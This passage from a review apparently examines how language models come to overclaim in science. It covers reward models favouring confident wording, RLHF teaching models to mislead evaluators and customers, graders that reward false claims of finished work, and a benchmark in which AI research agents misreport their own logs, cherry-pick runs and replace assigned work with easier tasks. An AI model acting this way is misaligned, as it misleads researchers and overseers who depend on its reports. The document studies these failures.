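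The starting model was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show another way overclaims could spread. If a model's most fluent and best organised write-ups are also its boldest, raters who reward the good organisation will also reward the boldness. The reward model is trained on which write-up won each comparison, without the reason. Instructing raters to ignore promotional language would not fix this, since the raters in the experiment were already indifferent or mildly hostile to the trait.

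### Reward models and confident wording

The evidence that reward models favour confident claims is fairly consistent. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence rating between 7 and 10 and the other with a random rating between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues also asked four models how sure they were of their answers to common-sense questions. The two without preference training gave a wide spread of ratings, while their trained counterparts mostly gave high ones.

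Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, a reward model should have preferred the hedged version, but all five preferred the plain one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

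However, a blanket hedge is different from the caveats that matter in a research paper. "I'm not entirely sure" adds little to the answer to a school mathematics problem, and a rater might reasonably find it annoying. A caveat such as "in one small model, trained with one seed" lets the reader see how far the result goes. These tests did not measure whether reward models penalize such precise caveats, and that penalty would be a more direct cause of overclaiming in science.

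Biases in reward models have changed over time. Older models tended to favour long answers, and developers selected training data to remove that tendency. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models had overcorrected, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. This might also penalise careful write-ups, since caveats add length.

The reward model can also be more biased than the people it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models chose vague or jargon-filled answers much more often than human readers did. So a reward model may misjudge write-ups even if its raters judged them well.

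### A test on scientific abstracts

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) comes closest to testing how models write research papers. Juzek and Ward gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the instruct model had also gone through instruction training and preference training. The instruct model used "nuanced" about 80 times as often as the base model, and "underscore" nearly 30 times as often.

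Juzek and Ward tested whether raters could be responsible by recruiting 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. Participants compared pairs of abstracts with the same topic and length, one of which contained many more of the words that the instruct model favoured. They preferred the one with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

By the formula, a preference of 52.4% could double the share of a favoured style from 20% to 40%, with β at 0.1. So a bias too small for anyone to notice in a single comparison could still change how a model writes. But the evidence for the bias is weak. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a simple test, which treats more than 4,000 ratings as independent although each participant gave many of them. Their regression allows for differences between participants and between items, and its estimate is only about 1.5 standard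 errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. (The very high significance they report for the regression comes from comparing the estimate with zero, not with 50%.)

The results for individual words also fit the theory poorly. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, but participants chose the abstracts containing it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have come to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing. The experiment tested vocabulary rather than overclaims, and it can't show how raters respond to the most obvious hype because Juzek and Ward had already removed abstracts with the most notorious AI words, including "groundbreaking".

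### Claims that the model's own information contradicts

To test whether RLHF increases overclaiming itself, researchers have to know what information the model had when it made the claim. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this information in a simulated shop, where a customer asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. They told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this information out. They then compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

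| What the Llama 3 assistant knew | Told the customer that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The case of the unknown feature resembles an overclaim in research, where a paper reports that a method works in conditions nobody tested. Training seems to have left the model's knowledge intact. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it about the same point in a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of each answer. After RLHF, these estimates were about as accurate as before, but the model's claims to customers matched them much less closely.

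The trained assistants also made more statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and it is close to spin. Before RLHF, paltering and unsupported claims harmed customers' decisions about equally. Afterwards, paltering did the most harm, and its effect was nearly twice as large as before. Checking whether each number in a paper is real would not catch this kind of overclaiming.

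The size of these effects depends a lot on the setting. The reward was the customer's satisfaction right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the phone had 5G. A salesperson rewarded the same way might behave no better. In 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues track rose by only 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% inside it. Another AI model did the labelling, and people who labelled such language for the researchers often disagreed with each other.

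### Learning to persuade, or failing to learn the task

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

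RLHF made evaluators approve more of the models' output but barely made the output more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' rate of mistaken approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Afterwards they were consistent, and sometimes included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing.

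Wen and colleagues presented this as something that emerges from standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and disagree. The software cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model had too little text to work out the answer. The reward model never received the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

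Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%, and they saw no sign that the newer model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Still, the original paper's claim about standard training now looks stronger than its evidence and may itself be an example of overclaiming.

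Members of the original team defend the design in a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique. They write that many companies also cut long inputs, and that the team withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This defence has some force for research write-ups, since a rater who compares two abstracts without the execution record is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. But the analogy is incomplete, because the model in the experiment usually lacked the information to be right, whereas an agent that writes up its own experiment has the results. Together, the two studies suggest that RLHF is most likely to reward persuasion when raters can't check the claims, and that a model will often learn to be right when it has the means and the reward model can recognise correct answers.

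### Following a model through its training

Most companies publish only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell which part of training caused a behaviour. A few open projects release a copy of the model after each stage. Their developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a base model to imitate good answers. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They usually finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically.

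Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 trivia questions to compare five base models with their post-trained versions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the words of its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Confident correct answers also became more common, but by a much smaller factor. For the Mistral model, about 4% of confident answers were wrong before post-training and about 25% were wrong after it. In versions saved after successive training stages, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference training then widened the top answer's lead, including when that answer was wrong. The link to overclaiming is indirect because these figures measure the probabilities a model gives to words,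 and a model can give a word a probability of 99% and still write a cautious sentence.

Two studies of sycophancy in models' outputs link it to direct preference optimization (DPO). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that in all four open projects it examined, later training made models more likely to agree with a view stated in the prompt. The sharpest rise came during DPO in the larger OLMo 3.1. For a research agent, the stated view might be a user's hope that the method works.

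Human raters may have had little to do with the rise in OLMo 3. For 125,000 of its training pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a large model as better and an answer from a much smaller model as worse. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Training only on the first set produced more sycophancy than training only on the second. Preference training can thus spread a habit that nobody has expressed a preference for, presumably because the large model's answers differ from the small model's in more ways than quality. This resembles the mechanism in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

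*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent commercial frontier models, unlike the open ones, resisted the pressure of an added "right?" at the end of a question. It suggests that their developers may use a training step that the open projects lack, but its data can't identify the step.

### Two rival explanations

Imitation of the hype and spin in the papers a model learned from must explain part of its overclaiming, since preference training needs some overclaims to start with. But imitation can't explain a model that overclaims more than its human sources. Juzek and Ward compared the instruct model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more than the human authors had. So for vocabulary, at least, something in later training pushed the model beyond its human sources.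 Nobody has made the same comparison for overclaims.

Weak automatic graders are a more serious alternative explanation for overclaiming. Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as scientific questions, where an AI judge checks each answer against a rubric, or list of requirements. If the judge accepts a model's claim to have done the work as proof, training will reward the claim even without any human preference for bold writing.

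*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a training run in which a judge scored the model's answers. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model described the derivation as if it had included it, stated that the text was at least 7,000 words long and added that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave the answer full marks. By the end of the run, an automatic search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for similar language. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

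The model's training before reinforcement learning also made a large difference here. The model had first imitated finished answers that a larger model wrote to satisfy the rubric. Another copy had received word-by-word guidance from the larger model on answers the copy wrote itself. Wang and colleagues then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning with the same judge. The search flagged only 1.7% of the guided copy's answers, and stricter grading barely changed its score. It seems that a lax grader doesn't inevitably produce false claims of success if the model has a good enough way to earn the reward honestly.

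Agents that use tools face the same problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI grader gave one attempt the maximum reward although the software had rejected 90 of the agent's malformed commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every attempt in the batch contained such rejections. The developers changed the grading to count only successful commands towards completing a task and to give no credit for claimed actions that had no visible effect. They also had to penalise malformed commands and shorten the attempts before training became stable. This failure is closer to fabrication than to loose wording, and it may resemble GPT-5.5's false reports of finished coding tasks more than any experiment on raters' preferences does.

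### A comparison that could separate the causes

The obvious test is to give the same experimental results to the base model, the preference-tuned model and the model after reinforcement learning, and have each write the abstract. The results would need to include failures, single-seed runs and unfinished tests. Judges who didn't know which model wrote each abstract would then check every claim against the results files.

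| Main cause | Where overclaims should increase | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of published papers | Already common in the base model, at about the human rate | Hype and spin typical of the field |
| Preference training | Between the SFT model and the preference-tuned model | Broader scope, fewer caveats, more certainty |
| Reinforcement learning with weak graders | After reinforcement learning | Claims of completed work that the record contradicts |

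The open projects make a first version of this test possible now, but the results would need careful interpretation. Base models don't follow instructions well, so they would need example abstracts to continue, and that format alone can change the results. Huang and colleagues checked for this by giving their finished models the same bare prompts as the base models. With those prompts, the finished models made confident errors less often, but still 4 to 14 times as often as the base models. The reinforcement learning in these projects also relies mostly on exact checks, so finding that it had no effect could make weak graders look harmless when nobody had tested them.

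A better experiment would train several copies of the same SFT model and change one thing at a time. One pair would go through reinforcement learning, one copy with a grader that accepts claims of success and the other with a grader that requires evidence. Another pair would learn from human choices between write-ups of the same results. One copy's raters would see only the write-ups, while the other's would also have the results files and time to read them. If overclaiming grew only in the copy whose raters lacked the files, the cause would be what developers let raters see rather than human feedback itself.

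## What language models do to claims when they summarise or edit papers

When a model summarises or edits someone else's paper, researchers can compare the model's claims directly with those in the original. This is easier than checking the claims against evidence, but it shows only whether the model changed them. A faithful summary of an overstated abstract is still overstated, and a model that departs from the original may be correcting it.

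### Summaries that broaden the finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. They coded a conclusion as generalised if it was in the present tense, made a recommendation, or was a "generic", meaning a statement about a whole category without a number or a word like "many". If the invented team from the first section had written "The trained model gave fewer deceptive answers on 200 test questions", a summary could broaden the sentence in any of these three ways.

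| Change | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Present tense | "The trained model gives fewer deceptive answers." |
| Generic | "This training makes language models less deceptive." |
| Recommendation | "Developers should use this training to reduce deception." |

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% already contained a generalised conclusion. Nearly all the models put one in a higher share of their summaries, and most did worse when told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

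| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, simple request | With the instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the abstracts, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They recommend Claude for summaries because its summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries and ChatGPT-4.5, which they class as overgeneralising, did so in 41%.

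They also compared summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as general as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the GPT models and DeepSeek as for the experts. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, which is a little over twice as many.

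A bigger problem is that the measure depends heavily on tense. In all eight tests for which Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, but writers often use the present tense for findings without meaning to generalise them. In one example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and the summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the patients and the comparison. Some changes matter more, such as when an abstract concluded that a vein operation was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully, and DeepSeek's summary called it "safe and effective". Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader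 conclusions. They suggest that developers could make models report results in the past tense, which would improve the score but would not correct an exaggerated effect.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of abstracts from Boutron's experiment with clinicians and asked the same questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians, and every model reacted more strongly than the clinicians had.

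This gap shows how much the models rely on the authors' wording, which is not quite the same as how wrong they are. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave one treatment 3 points after the neutral abstract and 7 after the version with spin. A low rating is correct for the neutral abstracts, which state outright that the treatment was not more effective. A clinician who looks at the numbers will find a failed primary outcome in both versions and may give similar ratings.

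The models were better at recognising spin than at discounting it. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, they were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet spin swayed even the models that scored above 80% more than it swayed the clinicians when rating treatments. When Yun and colleagues asked the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the average gap between ratings of spun and neutral abstracts fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The same request helped less with 150 abstracts from other medical fields, but GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of those abstracts, which may have been less neutral.

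Yun and colleagues then had the models rewrite the cancer abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three models, but no people, rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The models' ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, close to the gap when they rated the originals. The spin therefore remained in the summaries. There is no sign that it grew, though Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether models amplify spin.

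### How much of the literature AI has touched

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated how many papers had help from a language model. They used 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. For each word, they extended its 2018–2022 trend to predict how common it would have been without AI.

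The word "these", for instance, should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", and a share x of abstracts were AI-assisted, then:

0.33 × (1 − x) + x = 0.50

This gives x = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. The true share must be higher, because some assisted abstracts don't contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for large groups of words, so that nearly every assisted text would contain at least one. They estimated that 77% of papers from 2025 had AI assistance, and 89% of those from December.

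The method can't distinguish a grammar fix from a discussion section written by a model, and it counts a paper as assisted if any part of it contains vocabulary typical of a model. It also assumes that word use would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, so the estimate is too high if scientists have picked up words from AI-written text. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that such methods also can't separate a change in how many authors use models from a change in how detectable the models are.

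In 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimated share with AI assistance was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. Models are therefore most involved where authors interpret their results and have the most room to overclaim.

Some changes in the wording of papers fit the idea that models strengthen claims. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the arrival of language models. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. Hedges were already rare, so the drop amounts to about one fewer hedge for every twelve abstracts of 200 words. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 820,000 abstracts in which words such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional"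 became more common after ChatGPT's release. These trends can't show that models caused the changes, since the research and the authors also changed over the same years.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Good writing used to take effort, so readers could treat it as weak evidence that the authors had also been careful with the research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 2.1 million preprints to examine whether this still holds. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of quality.

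More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 ICLR submissions, and also for promotional language. Promotional language was associated with successful grant applications in the years before ChatGPT, but it may therefore be a weaker signal for reviewers now, or even a negative one.

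Kusumegi and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes. One possible explanation is that models tend to write complex prose, so the most complex papers in the AI-assisted group may be those whose authors delegated most of the writing, and those authors may have had weaker results to report. The detector was also trained on GPT-3.5 rewrites, and the data end in June 2024, before the current generation of models. Despite these limitations, a reader would still be wrong to trust a paper more for its elaborate prose.

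Authors still have a reason to keep using the tools. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred the AI-edited version of an abstract, compared with 27% to 28% for each of the human-written and fully AI-generated versions.

### The same text before and after

The most direct evidence on amplification comes from comparing a text with a model's version of it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. They then asked GPT-5.4 mini which version expressed more certainty, without telling it which was the original. People often disagree on such judgments, but in a test with 129 annotators, GPT-5.4 mini's answers were closer to the consensus than a typical annotator's.

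Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the certainty of the finding. Across paraphrases and news-style rewrites, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often. Belem and colleagues also compared equal numbers of cautious and confident findings. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the cautious findings, while models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. They needed equal numbers because a set of mostly cautious findings would give models more chances to raise certainty than to lower it.

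The imbalance was larger when the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 whole abstracts. They made 11% to 23% of the claims more certain, 3 to 11 times as many as they made less certain. Belem and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they had not checked the method for whole abstracts against human judgements.

Since a claim may pass through several rewrites before it reaches a decision-maker, they also had models paraphrase their own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. For sentences from radiology reports, which contain about three times as many hedges, the increases in certainty accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five.

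Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the bias had largely gone, but many individual sentences were still wrong. The evidence on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero because this cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more frequent, and these were mostly increases.

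Larger models also erred in different directions. When they rewrote findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in about 20%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%.

That caution is much stronger in later GPT models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. GPT-6 Astra retracted claims just as often when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers. Asking for accuracy had led most of the older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested to make broader claims, although those models were summarising.

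The models were often justified in weakening claims. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged GPT-6 Astra's changes to 58 claims, which it made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students considered 28 changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The 28 included every change to a claim that both considered overstated or contradicted. The caveats that models added were less useful. The students checked 60 of these, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant and only 16 were warranted.

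Models can also become more cautious when they criticise their own drafts, as research agents often do. After one round of self-review and revision, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one paper, the revision replaced the statement that a network "has better stability properties" with a statement that the authors did not claim this.

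None of the twelve models added unsupported caveats when asked only to polish a paragraph. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Belem and colleagues, because counting added caveats doesn't measure whether a model removed existing ones. However, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which studied essays rather than papers, found that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion even when asked for minimal or grammar-only edits.

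The evidence that models amplify claims is therefore strongest for certainty and scope, when they summarise or paraphrase cautious findings without being told to check them. The effect depends on the model, and asking it to scrutinise the claims can reverse the effect. There is hardly any direct evidence on promotional language. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) had models polish 1,000 abstracts from 2020, but measured only the complexity of their vocabulary and grammar. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that the phrase "our model significantly outperforms" was more common in papers after a model had modified them, but the increase seems to rest on a handful of occurrences. An easy way to get better evidence would be to count words from the list of 139 promotional adjectives in abstracts before and after AI editing.

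## What AI research agents report, compared with their own records

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, provides the main evidence on how well agents' papers match their execution records. Of its 135 agent-written papers, 114 failed a check for honest reporting. Smaller studies describe agents that report the best of many runs, or that explain a correct result in a way their own data contradict. But one project with more internal checking produced two weak papers in which the researchers found no misrepresentation.

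### Fifteen problems and nine agents

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 research problems, all unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and none is about AI alignment. An agent can do all the work in code. In one problem, it must find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. About half the problems are exploratory like this one, with no single score to improve.

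The scientists also said what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. One rubric covers the science and the files an agent must submit. The other covers integrity, with about 18 questions per paper, such as whether the method in the paper matches the code. The agents received all the conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the failures.

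Lee and colleagues set no time limit, and for six problems they gave each agent eight high-end graphics processors. Agents had often stopped before finishing in early trials, so software restarted each one until the agent judged its own submission complete, up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times, with access to the code and logs. A paper counted as meeting a condition only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings.

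No paper met all the conditions. None reached the standard the scientists set for the research itself, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, contained everything the task required. The agents differed greatly in integrity.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, of 15 | Integrity questions passed, on average | Papers that did not match the code | Papers with numbers that the record contradicted | Papers with false claims of completed work |
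|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

### How the papers departed from the work

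Across all nine agents, 90 papers did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that conflicted with the record, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had all three problems. Outright cheating was rare and appeared in only two papers, which presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's explanations and found that the agents had usually done something close to what they described. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described the training schedule as identical across conditions when the schedules differed, and a fourth described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Most of the unsupported numbers that the researchers checked by hand were real values reported for the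 wrong thing.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. Nine seeds are nearly as good as ten, unless the agent left out the tenth because its result was bad. A missing term in the simulation could undermine the whole conclusion. *Into the Unknown* doesn't weight failures by how much they change the finding, so the figure of 114 covers everything from a wrong count to a study that didn't test what it claimed to test. Lee and colleagues describe all 114 papers as "not honest", which is too strong for some of them, since a paper is counted if it fails a single question and the rubric doesn't measure intent.

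Other mismatches are harder to excuse. *Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes a method for checking agent-written papers against their code. One of its categories is for papers that name a dataset when the code generates synthetic data or uses only a small part of the real dataset. Readers would believe that the paper's method had worked on real data.

The agents could have caught many of these errors, because they had access to the same files as the judge. To find out why they didn't, Lee and colleagues read the full working logs of 64 randomly chosen runs. In 58, they found what they call lenient self-verification, in which the agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it.

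Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second script to check whether all the experiments had finished. This script took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on that result in later reviews of its work. The output files did contain all 41 runs, so only a comparison with the plan would have revealed the error.

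The same reading of the logs found 34 runs in which an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway, and 21 in which it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier. These failures to do the research become overclaims only if the paper hides them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed the efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three other materials it tried. It then wrote the paper around those results, so a reader would not be misinformed even though the research fell short.

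### How much the result depends on the grading

A paper fails the integrity check if it fails a single question, so long papers are more likely to fail. An agent that passed each of 18 questions independently 95% of the time would pass all 18 on about 40% of its papers (0.95^18). This strictness explains only part of the result. Lee and colleagues also counted papers that passed at least 90% of the questions, which allows one failure in a typical paper. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on nine each. The other six agents still passed on none.

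The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and came out first. To check for favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. Claude also failed the OpenAI agents' papers least often, on 1.3% of the integrity questions, compared with 8.1% for papers by Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for those by the open-weight models. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain why the OpenAI agents did best.

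The number of failures is less certain than the ranking of the agents because it depends on the judge. Of those 30 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra partly because it is more consistent. When each judge graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time on 87% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 69%. A consistent judge can still be too harsh, and nobody has established which of the two is closer to a human expert.

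Lee and colleagues compared the automatic grading with human opinion by sending scientists three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers and asking whether each had achieved its goal. The grading agreed with the scientists on all 41 points they raised. Among weaknesses that a journal reviewer might raise, it agreed with 83% of those the rubrics covered. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise poor science, but much weaker evidence about integrity, because a scientist who reads only the paper can't tell whether the agent ran nine seeds or ten. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could show which faults the judge missed, but not whether it reported faults that weren't there.

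### Reporting the best of many runs

An agent can also mislead readers with numbers that match its files. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, self-distillation policy optimisation, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

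According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the full report, the agents ran many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes show they knew about it. Without the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset is especially misleading. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times and tests each run on four datasets, and luck alone moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of the ten scores on any one dataset will average about 1.5 points above the true level, so an average of the best scores will also be about 1.5 points too high. If the agent instead reported all four scores from the single run with the best average, good and bad luck would partly cancel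 out, and the average would be only about 0.8 points too high. Choosing the scores separately also misrepresents the model, because no single run achieved all four.

In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' *Into the Unknown*, the judge failed papers on only 5% of the questions about selective reporting, compared with 52% of those about whether the paper matches the code. The rate may be low partly because exploratory problems offer less to gain from picking the highest score. The judge may also have missed some cases, since selection is hard to see without a complete list of attempts. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, and the required records included per-seed training logs and lists of attempted work.

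### Correct results with wrong explanations

Papers also explain why a result came out as it did, and readers use the explanation to decide where else the result will hold. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested such explanations in 28 runs of a physics task. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, and two other models did the remaining eight.

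In seven of the 28 runs, the agent's data supported its result, but the agent either defended the result with an explanation that the data contradicted or claimed that the result held under conditions it had not tested. Three of the seven were among the five runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 received only the research question.

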